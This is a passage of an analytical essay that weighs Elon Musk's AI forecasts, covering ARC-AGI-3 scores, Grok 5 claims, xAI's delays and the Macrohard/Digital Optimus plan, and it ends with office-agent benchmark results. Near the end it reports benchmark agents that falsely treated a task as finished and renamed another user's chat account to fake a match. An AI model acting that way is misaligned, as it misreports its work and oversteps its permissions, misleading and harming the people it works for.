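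The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Astra two scores on the same day in September, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

The scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can remember. The 62.7 percent score comes from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and the 99.9 percent score comes from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The lower score is the right one for comparing models. But Musk's prediction is about what AI can do, and a model with good supporting software is still AI, so the higher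 score can reasonably count when judging his prediction. Even so, a perfect score on puzzles that people can solve would show only that AI has caught up with people, not that it is smarter than the smartest of them. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

AI does less well on long pieces of ordinary work. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). An employee who needed help that often would not be considered the most capable person in the world, even if they were excellent at mathematics.

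Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks such failures no longer come from a lack of intelligence. He wrote on 22 November that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). By "plumbing" he seems to have meant connecting AI to the systems it must work with. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* reports that he took the proof as a sign that machines are overtaking the best human experts.

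Wang competes with Musk and has no reason to vindicate him, but Meta is spending at least $135 billion this year, largely on AI infrastructure, so it has its own interest in people believing that superintelligence is near. If Wang is right, the Davos and August forecasts could have different outcomes. An AI might be smarter than any human and still fail at much digital work because it lacks a company's unwritten knowledge or cannot use its software. Whether such an AI counts as smarter depends partly on the definition, since people usually expect a smart colleague to be able to pick up the know-how of a new job.

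### The sceptics and their record

Marcus argued in his post of 2 September, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that AI is nowhere near Musk's forecasts. His main example was that AI systems still make things up, which capable people usually avoid. He also wrote that the number of his ten challenges to Miles Brundage that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The deadline for those challenges is the end of 2027, so they fit the August forecast better than the Davos one. Marcus did not go through them one by one, which makes his count hard to check.

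The November Riemann proof makes such a low count harder to defend. It comes close to completing two of the five tasks in the 2022 bet, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and converting proofs into computer-checkable form. It does not strictly meet either condition, because Alpöge guided the work and the proof was new, but it is a computer-verified argument 1,700 times longer than the coding task required. AI has clearly improved a lot at this kind of task since 2022.

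Part of the post is about Musk's other forecasts, of a billion humanoid robots five times as productive as people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that this was a "hallucination", since no robot now in use is even 1 percent as productive as a human. Brooks may well be right, but his objection doesn't apply to the August forecast, because that forecast excludes physical work.

Marcus also predicted that readers could return "in two years (or two weeks)" and find Musk making nearly the same forecast with a later date. About three weeks later, in his September statement, Musk kept the end of 2027 but added 2028 as a fallback.

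Musk's defenders reply that sceptics have a poor record too. NDTV reported that when Yann LeCun mocked the claim of superintelligence in November, one user told him that he sounded "like I did in 2024 mocking ChatGPT", which could not then count the letters in "strawberry". Benchmark results support the defenders' point. Anyone who concluded from the best ARC-AGI-3 score in March, 0.5 percent, that AI could not learn unfamiliar rules was badly wrong by September. Even Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who had kept to the same forecast for almost two decades, brought his date forward on 25 November.

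At least one sceptical prediction held up, however. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on formal verification would help mathematics more than other fields, which fits the events of November well. ARC-AGI-3 is not mathematics, but a game also gives a clear signal when the player has succeeded. AI seems to have improved fastest where a computer can check whether an answer is right. There is no such check for a good novel or a sound business decision, and Musk's AI would have to beat the best people at producing both, among other things.

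AI progressed faster in 2025 than LeCun or Marcus expected, but slower than Musk predicted. The sceptics' mistakes are therefore also weaker evidence for Musk's dates than his defenders suppose.

### What would have to happen by 31 December

The Davos forecast has a few weeks left, and the result depends on the same two readings as the forecast for 2025.

No human could match the total score of an AI that knows more medicine, law and languages than any one person and can also do mathematics at the level of Astra or Claude. It is hard to think of a reasonable set of desk tasks on which one person would now score higher overall. A year earlier the average person still did slightly better than the best model at unfamiliar puzzles, but that gap has closed. On this looser reading the forecast has probably come true, and Musk deserves credit for it, although he first predicted it for 2025.

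On the stricter reading, AI must beat specialists at their own work. Starting from Musk's examples of 2023, at least four things would have to be true of the best AI by 31 December:

- **Writing:** it can write a novel that readers who do not know the author judge to be as good as the work of leading novelists.
- **Physics:** it can make a discovery that physicists confirm, without a physicist supplying the strategy.
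- **Mathematics:** it can solve a major problem when the person in charge only states the problem.
- **Long projects:** it can finish months of skilled work with no more help than a top professional would need.

None of these had happened publicly by the start of December. The third is the closest to happening, and repeating the Riemann result without an expert's guidance would nearly meet it. The first and fourth look unlikely within weeks, given how often people still had to step in during tasks of a few hours.

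A capability can exist before anyone has confirmed it. Physicists will need much longer than a month to decide whether Chandrasekaran's theory is right, and testing an AI on a project that lasts months takes months. A fair judge should therefore be willing to look again in 2027 if new tests show what the models of December 2026 could do. The judge should consider only models that existed by the deadline, so that progress made in 2027 doesn't count towards a prediction about 2026.

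If the prediction failed on the stricter reading, part of the Davos forecast would also remain open, because Musk's outer limit was the end of 2027. His deadline for superhuman digital work is the same day.

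## The claim that Grok 5 would reach AGI

In October 2025 Musk put the chance that Grok 5, xAI's next major model, would achieve AGI "at 10% and rising", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026). Most of his AI forecasts could come true through any company's model, so this one should be easier to check because it concerns only one. xAI had still not released Grok 5 by 3 December 2026.

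### What Musk said about Grok 5

In other posts, Musk wrote of AI "capable of doing anything a human with a computer can do". This description is more specific than "smarter than any human" because it limits the test to work done at a computer, but "a human" could mean a typical person or an expert. He thought AI smarter than all humans and computers combined was probably another three to five years away.

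He also wrote that Grok 5 would be better at AI engineering than Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. He did not hedge this claim, although he gave the model only a 10% chance of being AGI. The two statements are compatible because a model can excel at engineering but do other work poorly.

In November 2025, at an investment conference held by the fund manager Baron Capital, Musk said he thought Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin on every measure, according to Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*. In January 2026 he said it might get a nearly perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, and would probably point out errors in the questions. He called Grok 4 "primitive" by comparison and recalled that it had scored about 52 percent without the visual questions, as LatestLY's *Grok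 5 Release in 2026* (2026) reported.

Grok 5 was planned to have about 6 trillion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. By April 2026, a version with 10 trillion was also planned, and Musk thought the main stage of its training could take only two months, according to Geeky Gadgets' *Inside the Grok 5 Roadmap*. A model's parameter count does not show how much data it was trained on, so one X user was wrong to infer from the 6 trillion figure that Grok 5 had twice as much training data as Grok 4, which reportedly had 3 trillion parameters. Size is not a reliable guide to ability either. Under the April plan, Grok 4.5 was to have only 1.5 trillion parameters, half of Grok 4's reported total, yet xAI called it the company's most capable model when it came out in July.

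On 14 September 2026, someone asked Musk on X how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家), in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), he replied that it would be Grok 5. If this was a forecast, he had gone from a 10 percent chance to near certainty in eleven months without giving a reason. He may only have meant that Grok 5 was the model to ask about. In the same conversation, he said more cautiously that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available.

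### What a 10 percent chance commits him to

No single outcome can prove Musk's 10 percent estimate wrong. If Grok 5 turns out to be a good but ordinary model, he can truthfully say that he thought this was the most likely result, and if it turns out to be AGI, he can say that he saw the possibility early.

The 10 percent figure still has a meaning, which a bet can illustrate. Someone who believes it should be willing to stake $1 on Grok 5 being AGI if the profit from winning is more than $9. At exactly $9, the bet breaks even on average, because one win in ten covers nine losses.

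Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that Grok 5 reaches AGI at 1 percent, compared with Musk's 10 percent. Failure would be very weak evidence against Musk's estimate, because it is 90 percent likely on his estimate and 99 percent likely on the sceptic's, a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in the sceptic's favour. Success would be fairly strong evidence for Musk's estimate, because it is ten times as likely on his estimate as on the sceptic's.

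Grok 5 is one case, and only a long series of similar forecasts could show that Musk's 10 percent estimate is too high. If he gave the same chance to many unrelated events and his estimates were right, about a tenth of the events should happen. There would still be a 12 percent chance that none of the first 20 happened. The chance of seeing only failures would fall below 5 percent after 29 events.

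The words "and rising" add less to Musk's 10 percent estimate than they seem to. They may mean only that the estimate had gone up in recent weeks. If he expected it to keep going up, he should have given a higher number already, because a person who knows they will believe 20 percent next month has reason to believe 20 percent now. If 10 percent is right, the estimate must eventually fall to zero nine times out of ten.

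The figure is also hard to reconcile with his unhedged prediction soon afterwards, in January 2026, that AGI would arrive that year. He still expected Grok 5 within months at that point. Either his estimate for Grok 5 had risen steeply by then, or he expected another model to reach AGI first.

Some of his other claims about Grok 5 are much easier to refute. If a rival scores higher on even one respected benchmark, that would disprove the claim that Grok 5 will be the smartest AI on every measure. Anyone will be able to look up the exam score. Testing the comparison with Karpathy would require a set of engineering tasks and Karpathy's cooperation, but that claim is at least about one named person. When xAI releases the model, these claims will be a better test of Musk's judgement than his 10 percent estimate.

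### Announced and actual release dates

Musk has also given release dates for Grok models, and these are simple to judge.

| Model | When he gave the date | Date given | Actual release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | July 2024 | End of 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Grok 3.5 | April 2025 | Early May 2025 | Never under that name | 2 months, if Grok 4 counts as the same model |
| Grok 4 | June 2025 | Just after 4 July 2025 | 9 July 2025 | None |
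| Grok 5 | August 2025 | End of 2025 | Not by 3 December 2026 | At least 11 months |
| Grok 5 | November 2025 | End of March 2026 | Not by 3 December 2026 | At least 8 months |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 | None |
| Grok 4.6 | – | – | 12 August 2026 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 21 September 2026 | – |
| Grok 4.8 | November 2026 | Limited release by mid-November 2026 | No general release by 10 November 2026 | – |

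Musk has been accurate when a release was days away, except with Grok 3.5. He said Grok 4.5 would reach the public on Thursday 9 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), and developers could use it on the Wednesday. At the end of April 2025 he promised subscribers an early version of Grok 3.5 the following week, but it did not come. In June he suggested calling the model Grok 4 instead, and xAI released Grok 4 in July.

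Musk's longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. Grok 3 took about 1.3 times as long as he had predicted. In August 2025 he wrote that Grok 5 would be out by the end of the year, less than five months away, and would be "crushingly good". It had still not been released by 3 December 2026, almost sixteen months later, so it has taken at least 3.3 times as long as he predicted. Measured against the new date he gave in November 2025, it has taken at least 2.8 times as long.

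xAI kept releasing models in the meantime. Between 8 July and 21 September 2026 it brought out Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, the last of which Deutscher (2026) described in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. It seems to have skipped Grok 4.4, which the April plan had placed before 4.5. The company could have called one of these models Grok 5 and met a deadline of sorts, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. But since xAI decides which model gets the name, the Grok 5 that people eventually test may be quite different from the one Musk had in mind in October 2025.

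Grok 4.8 has also been slow. In mid-September, Musk expected it to finish training that week. On 10 November, he said the main stage of training was done and the model was now in reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and reward. He said engineers had rewritten the software for this stage from scratch, "which took some extra time", and had needed to clean up a lot of training data, as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. He planned to give it to a limited group of users later that week, but called it "not yet incredible".

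### How Grok compares with its rivals

Before Musk predicted AGI in autumn 2025, xAI had built Grok 4, a leading model when it came out. In July 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, gave Grok 4 a score of 73 on its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 70 on the same version of the index, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus scored 64.

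By June 2026, models from more than ten competitors, including several from China, measured better than Grok 4, Omni reported. Grok 4 was almost a year old and the competing models were newer, but xAI's next major model should have replaced it by then. Semafor's *Musk acts fast, but can it last?* argues that Musk had nearly caught up with the leaders in 2025 and then "took his eye off the ball". It says he realised too late that a model needs a product around it, such as OpenAI's Codex, before it can do useful work as an agent.

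Musk admitted at a conference in March 2026 that "Grok is currently behind in coding," as quoted in Tangermann's *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*. The same week, he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. The company aimed to catch up in coding by the middle of the year, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*.

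In July Musk called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class", a comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, and said it was faster and cheaper, as Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut* reported. On 12 August xAI claimed that Grok 4.6 was as intelligent as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026).

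He was less confident in private. About three days later, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, and Musk spoke to Cursor's staff by video. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reported that he told them SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind competitors and that he was not used to losing. Pearl (2026) noted in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* that this account comes from five anonymous insiders. The Chinese journalist Dong (董) reported in *马斯克坦承Grok落后，收购Cursor只为追赶AI对手* that Musk named Anthropic as the company in front. His admission that the whole AI unit was behind was broader than the one in March, which covered only coding.

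That same month he temporarily renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". The New York Times reported this on 23 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). SpaceX was selling computing capacity to Anthropic, whose monthly payments, $1.25 billion under the earlier agreement, are due to reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything in the contract.

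xAI's decline is awkward for Musk's main argument about AGI, which starts from the growth of computing hardware. During 2025 xAI reportedly used less than half of the capacity of its Colossus data centre, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). It had more hardware than it could use and still fell behind. Something else was holding it back, and its own explanations point to software, training data and the way the company was organised. Anyone who had predicted Grok's progress from the number of chips in Memphis would have been far too optimistic.

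### The promise to catch up

According to ITHome, Musk said on 14 September 2026 that Grok 4.7 was roughly as capable as Anthropic's Opus 5. He predicted that Grok 4.8 would be clearly better, that Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and that Grok 5 might then surpass them all. xAI released Grok 4.7 a week later. The next day, Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5.

Almost three months after that forecast, xAI has not caught up. In November, Musk conceded that xAI's unreleased Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs about as well on most work as Fable 5.1, its top model in mid-September. By these accounts, Grok 4.8 was still below the level Musk had hoped Grok 4.9 would reach. Michael Nicolls, the president of the AI division, also told staff that month that they were falling behind Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK.

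These admissions are better evidence than xAI's claims of parity, because Musk and Nicolls had a strong incentive to present Grok favourably. But the admissions are still opinions, not test scores. Musk gave no benchmark results for Grok 4.8, and a model can improve a good deal during reinforcement learning.

The company has since narrowed its work. It ended its AI companion project in September, and in November it disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. These cuts may help the main model, but they also suggest that xAI cannot pursue all its projects at once.

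Musk's newest deadline, for Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5, falls between 10 January and 10 February 2027. If xAI releases Grok 5 in that period, the model will have taken about 3.7 times as long as he first predicted. Grok 5 would need to do much more than beat Opus 5.5 to justify his other claims. Anthropic already has newer models, so Grok 5 could do that without leading the field, let alone doing everything a person can do with a computer.

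## Macrohard, the plan for a software company run only by AI

Musk also wants Grok to do the work of a whole company. On 14 July 2025 he announced plans on X for a "multi-agent AI software company" within xAI, according to The Daily Star's *Musk launches new company called ‘Macrohard’* (2025). On 1 August xAI applied for a US trademark on the name Macrohard, as Particle.news' *Musk Touts xAI’s ‘Macrohard’ as an AI-Run Software Platform to Rival Microsoft* reported. The name replaces each half of "Microsoft" with its opposite, a joke Musk had already made in 2021.

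Musk announced the project by name on 22 August, when he invited people to join xAI and help build "a purely AI software company". According to NDTV (2025), he wrote that the name was tongue-in-cheek, "but the project is very real!" He did not say when the company would exist.

### The argument that AI could replace a software company

In the same post, which Quartz quotes, Musk reasoned that firms like Microsoft make no physical hardware, so it should be possible in principle to "simulate them entirely with AI". With the missing steps filled in, the argument is:

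1. Companies such as Microsoft do not manufacture physical hardware.
2. A company that manufactures nothing does all its work on computers.
3. AI can, in principle, do any work that people do on computers.
4. Therefore AI can, in principle, simulate such a company entirely.

Musk stated only the first step and the conclusion. The words "in principle" make the conclusion fairly modest, because something can be possible in principle for decades before anyone does it. He later forecast that AI would not be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level until the end of 2027.

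The claim that Microsoft manufactures nothing is roughly true, since other firms build even its Xbox consoles. Musk extended the point to other companies in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said that Apple sends files to China and Nvidia sends files to Taiwan, so the output of the most valuable companies is digital. He concluded that anyone with a "human emulator", an AI that uses a computer as a person does, could create one of the world's most valuable companies "overnight".

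But a company that manufactures nothing can still have plenty of physical work to do. Microsoft, for example, runs data centres, which need land, electricity and technicians to replace broken machines. Particle.news reports that Musk wants Macrohard to do anything short of manufacturing and to have other firms make physical products, as Apple does. Macrohard would then depend on other companies' human staff, even if it had none of its own.

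Legal responsibility is harder to hand over to AI than a software firm's daily work, most of which happens on a screen, such as writing and testing code, sending invoices and answering support messages. Suppose Macrohard sells a hospital a program for managing patients' medicines, and a fault doubles some of the doses. AI might find and repair the fault within minutes, but the hospital will still want compensation, and a regulator will want to know who approved the release. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every company director to be a human being. SpaceX could supply the directors and accept the liability, but those directors would have to check the AI's decisions or answer for decisions they had not checked.

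Customers' trust also depends on more than good software. LibreOffice, a free set of office programs, has offered much of what Microsoft Office does for years, yet companies still pay Microsoft. They have files, trained staff and contracts that depend on its products, and they expect it to still be in business in ten years. An AI that copied every Microsoft program perfectly would not win Microsoft's customers just by doing so.

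Someone has to decide what software to build. AI can read sales figures and complaints, but a company may need a year or more to find out whether a new product was a good idea, and it can lose a lot of money in the meantime. The owner has to decide how much to risk. If Musk made those decisions himself, Macrohard would not be run only by AI.

Musk expects companies without people to outcompete companies that employ them. He told Patel that whole skyscrapers of people once did calculations that a laptop with a spreadsheet can now do, and that a spreadsheet would be worse if people calculated some of its cells. The comparison fits jobs in which a person does what the machine does, only more slowly. But the spreadsheet did not replace the people who decided what to calculate, and a company run only by AI would have to replace them as well.

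Musk planned to make money first from customer service, which he valued at close to $1 trillion a year. He argued that the work doesn't require exceptional ability and that AI could use the same programs as outsourced staff, so clients would not have to connect it to their old systems. xAI would then move on to harder work, such as chip design. The order is sensible, but $1 trillion is too high a revenue figure for a business that also promises to charge "a fraction of the cost". If Macrohard served the entire market at a tenth of today's prices, its revenue would be about $100 billion a year, unless the lower prices led companies to buy much more service.

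### The first design, with hundreds of agents

In the 2025 design, Grok would create hundreds of specialised agents, some for coding and some for generating other material, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk Takes Aim at Bill Gates’ Microsoft with New AI Venture*. Together, the agents would write, test and use software.

Suppose the product is a calendar app. Grok would divide the job into parts, such as storing appointments, sending reminders and drawing the screen. Coding agents would write each part, and other agents would test whether the parts worked together. Agents standing in for customers would then open the app, add a meeting and try to move it to another day. If they could not find the button for this, the coding agents would redesign the screen, and the cycle would repeat until the app worked well.

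The simulated customers are the cleverest part of this design, because a program can pass every technical test and still confuse its users, and companies usually learn this slowly, from complaints. But if Grok acts as both the programmer and the customer, it may miss the same problems in both roles. For example, an agent trained on thousands of software manuals may easily find a button that a retired teacher would miss.

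By early 2026, Macrohard's emphasis had moved from making software to using it. Fortune (2026) described the project as an effort to build an agent that could do anything a white-collar worker can. At a staff meeting in February, xAI presented goals ranging from simulating basic computer use to modelling entire companies, according to AIChief. Toby Pohlen, the co-founder who was about to lead the project, told colleagues that there "should be rocket engines fully designed by AI".

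This change made the potential market much larger, because an AI that can use any program could work in any office, not only at a software firm. It also made the product less like a company, since an AI office worker still needs somebody to give it work.

### Digital Optimus

On 11 March 2026 Musk announced that Macrohard was a joint project of xAI and Tesla, also called Digital Optimus after Tesla's humanoid robot. Knobloch's *Macrohard* reports that the plan was to merge xAI's project with an agent Tesla was developing.

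The system has two parts. A Tesla model processes the past five seconds of screen video and of keyboard and mouse actions, then carries out the next action. Grok, which Musk called a "navigator", interprets the overall task and directs the Tesla model. Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026) reports that Musk compared the parts to the two kinds of thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The Tesla model would be System 1, which is fast and instinctive, and Grok would be System 2, which is slow and deliberate.

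xAI's earlier version of Macrohard learned from screenshots, according to Sherwood News. A screenshot shows a single moment, so an agent that relies on screenshots may miss a warning that appears briefly, or click on a button just as the page moves. Video shows what is changing. It also produces far more data, which is why a small, fast model is useful.

Tesla has experience with this kind of problem. Musk told Patel that a Tesla car takes in 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, mostly video, and turns it into 2 kilobytes a second of control instructions. That is a reduction of 750,000 to 1, and the car's software has to work out which details matter. An agent operating a computer, or "a self-driving computer" as Musk called it, also receives a stream of images and produces a few clicks and keystrokes.

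The comparison has limits. A driver can usually handle the next few seconds by looking at the road, but an office worker often needs to remember something from an hour or a month ago. At the car's rate of 36 images a second, five seconds of video would contain 180 images, but none would show an email the agent had read a minute earlier. Grok would have to remember everything older than those five seconds. Office procedures, such as approving expenses, also vary more between companies than driving rules do between places.

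Musk claimed that no other company could yet do this, but agents that could operate a computer were already available from Anthropic (since October 2024) and OpenAI (since January 2025). His claim can only be about working in real time from continuous video, and he would need to show that this makes an agent better at office work, not just faster.

### How it would handle an invoice

Suppose a timber merchant emails a small building firm an invoice for $4,180, and the firm's owner asks Digital Optimus to deal with it. Musk has described the system only in outline, so the details are illustrative.

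1. Grok makes a plan: open the invoice, compare it with the original order, enter it in the accounting program and pay it.
2. Grok directs the Tesla model to open the invoice. The Tesla model finds the email on the screen, moves the pointer to the attachment and clicks.
3. The invoice takes two seconds to load. The Tesla model detects from the video that the page is still changing, and waits.
4. Grok stores the merchant's name and the amount, because the invoice will soon drop out of the five-second video.
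5. The Tesla model opens the order, which shows a price of $3,980. Grok has to work out whether the extra $200 is a delivery charge, a mistake or an attempt at fraud.
6. If Grok accepts the invoice, the Tesla model types the figures into the accounting program and clicks on the button to pay.

The system needs no special connection to the email or accounting program, which is the main attraction of working from the screen. It can use old software designed only for people.

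The fifth step is the hardest, and better video processing would not help much with it. The merchant may have phoned to explain the delivery charge. A clerk would remember the call, but the explanation would not have appeared on the screen. Grok could ask the owner, and for a payment of this size it probably should. But if it asks about every small difference, the owner will save little time.

The chance of an error also grows with the length of the task. Suppose the invoice takes 40 clicks and keyboard entries. If each one is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 to the fortieth power, or about 67 percent. At 99.9 percent it rises to 96 percent, but a firm with 1,000 invoices a month would still have about 39 with an error. Grok might correct some errors in time, such as a wrong amount still on the screen, but a payment to the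 wrong account would be harder to undo.

### Parked cars and charging stations

Musk said Digital Optimus would run on Tesla's AI4 chip, which he priced at $650, together with xAI's more expensive Nvidia hardware. Tesla's new cars already have the AI4 chip. According to Teslarati's *What is Digital Optimus?* (2026), Tesla planned to let parked cars do office work and to install millions of dedicated units at its Supercharger stations, where about 7 gigawatts of power are available.

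If the system works, the chip is cheap. Spread over three years, $650 is about 60 cents a day, much less than an office worker earns in an hour. The price may have risen since March. Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026) reports that Musk said the AI4 computer had roughly doubled in cost because components had become more expensive. If the chip's price also doubled, it would still cost only about $1.20 a day.

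The cost of Grok matters more, because Grok is too large for the AI4 chip and would have to run in a data centre. One Nvidia machine might direct many agents if the Tesla model calls Grok only once a minute, but most of the saving disappears if it calls every few seconds. Musk did not say how often he expected these calls.

The charging stations probably have enough power for the units. Split among 2 million units, 7 gigawatts would give each one 3.5 kilowatts, far more than a car's computer uses. But the stations need the same power to charge cars, so the units might have to slow down at busy times.

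Parked cars have other problems. They run on batteries and may have a poor internet connection, and their owners can drive off in the middle of a task. A company might also hesitate to process its payroll on a computer in a stranger's garage, even with strong encryption. The owners would want payment for the electricity and perhaps for the use of the computer they bought. The charging stations avoid most of these problems, so they seem the more practical half of the plan.

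### What happened to the project

Macrohard had lost leaders and engineers before Musk announced the joint version. He told xAI's staff on 11 February 2026 that it would be one of the company's four core areas, alongside the Grok chatbot, coding and video, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Two of its leaders left that month. Pohlen took over and left after 16 days, according to Business Insider's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls as Tesla ramps up a similar AI agent*. Nearly two dozen engineers also quit or moved to other teams.

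The collection of training data, which had involved more than 600 outside contractors according to the South Korean site Digital Today, had also stopped. An internal memo described several defects in the model and called for changes to how xAI gathered data. The company first expected to resume within two to four weeks, but had not done so when Digital Today published its report. Sherwood News also mentions an apparent hiring freeze, and notes that the AI worker did not yet exist, although "MACROHARD" had been painted on the roof of a data centre. On 16 March Fortune wrote that xAI had reportedly paused the project.

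Much of this appears to come from the Business Insider report, so other outlets that repeat it do not independently confirm it. But Musk's decisions fit the account. eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* reports that he moved Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, to restart Macrohard. Tesla's Autopilot team, which works on driver assistance, took over some of the project's tasks and computing resources. The reported pause is therefore compatible with the new joint project, because xAI's version could stall while Tesla's continued.

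The move was awkward for Musk because he had written in September 2024 that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI" and that xAI's models were too large to run on the computers in Tesla's cars. Electrek argues that the joint project contradicts him and helps the shareholders who are suing him over the founding of xAI. His point about model size still holds, because Grok would run in a data centre and only the smaller model would run in the car. His claim that Tesla had no need to license anything is harder to defend, because Tesla's agent now depends on Grok to choose its actions.

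SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding-tool maker Cursor a year after the Macrohard announcement. The purchase could help with Musk's original plan for AI that writes software, but it is less useful for Digital Optimus, which is supposed to use existing programs.

The Cursor deal is also evidence about the argument behind Macrohard, because if AI could already simulate a software company entirely, SpaceX could have built its own copy of Cursor for much less. But a copy would not have come with Cursor's customers, experienced staff or knowledge of how programmers work, which presumably accounted for a large part of the price.

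### The state of the project in December 2026

Musk expected Digital Optimus to be ready for users about six months after the announcement, around September 2026, according to Teslarati, a site generally favourable to Tesla. There is no sign that either company had launched it by 3 December. A small private trial could have escaped notice, but a general release to Tesla owners would have been hard to miss.

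Tesla's list of highlights for the third quarter, published on 21 October, supports the same conclusion. The list, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), does not mention Digital Optimus or any computing units at charging stations, although it is detailed enough to include more than 2,100 new charging stalls and the start of production of the physical Optimus robot.

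The closest feature Tesla has released is Grok Bot, in the Cybercab, its driverless two-seater. It lets passengers use their email, calendar and files by voice through what Tesla calls "Connectors", which appear to be direct links to other services. If so, Grok Bot relies on the kind of integration Musk hoped to avoid, and Tesla has not yet released the agent that works from the screen.

Digital Optimus is therefore late. Almost nine months have passed instead of the predicted six, so the delay ratio is about 1.45 and rising. The delay is short compared with Grok 5's, and a release in early 2027 would still count as a late fulfilment.

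Musk's announcement of Macrohard set no deadline for the company and no criterion for judging whether the plan had succeeded. A reasonable criterion would be that the company sells a product to paying customers while no employee writes, tests, prices or supports it. The company could still have human owners and directors, since the law requires them, and contractors to look after the data centres. An outsider would need to inspect its records over several months to make sure that employees weren't doing any of this work.

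Whether Macrohard qualified as "purely" AI would depend largely on how strictly one applied the word. Particle.news describes agents working with "minimal human oversight", which is an easier standard. A company with five people who approved each new version of its software might meet it, but would not be purely AI.

No product on sale under either name is known to meet even the easier standard. A finished Digital Optimus would not meet it by itself, because it would do an employee's work. It could pay the building firm's invoices, but someone would still have to find customers, agree prices and decide what to build.

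xAI would be an obvious place to try out a company run by AI, since most of its own work is digital and Musk controls it, but in August 2026 it still had several hundred human engineers.

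## How AI agents perform when given the work of a company

Macrohard has no product on sale, so nobody can judge it by its results. But Musk's argument was about what AI in general can do, and researchers have given company work to agents from several other developers. If a company run only by AI were near, the best of those agents should already do most ordinary office work without help.

### A simulated software firm and a real research institute

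An early test came close to Musk's original plan. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulated a software start-up with its own code repository, shared files, project tracker and chat system, and used language models to play the agents' colleagues. The agents received 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance, administration and other office work. Each task had checkpoints, such as getting a server to run or asking the right finance director a question, and an agent completed the task only if it passed all of them.

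In results added in 2025, the best agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 percent of the tasks at an average cost of about $4 each. Agents did better at programming than at administration and finance, which most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers have concentrated on coding and because companies keep their office records private, which leaves little to train on.

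Some failures were mistakes that few employees would make. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and treated the task as finished. Another could not find the person it needed in the chat system, so it changed a different user's name to that person's.

Macrohard's first design had hundreds of agents, but in one comparison a team of agents did worse than a single agent. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The single agent completed 8.6 percent of the tasks and the team completed 4.0 percent, partly because the team lost its progress when one agent handed work to another. This is only weak evidence against teams of agents, because the two systems also differed in other ways and the model is now old.

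In a much more recent test at a real organisation, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they apply to people. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. An Epoch AI researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task.

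That is fast progress, but the 65 percent is the share of points earned on a marking scheme, not the share of tasks finished. A report that meets two thirds of its requirements may still contain a wrong figure, which someone has to find before the report can go out.

### Freelance projects

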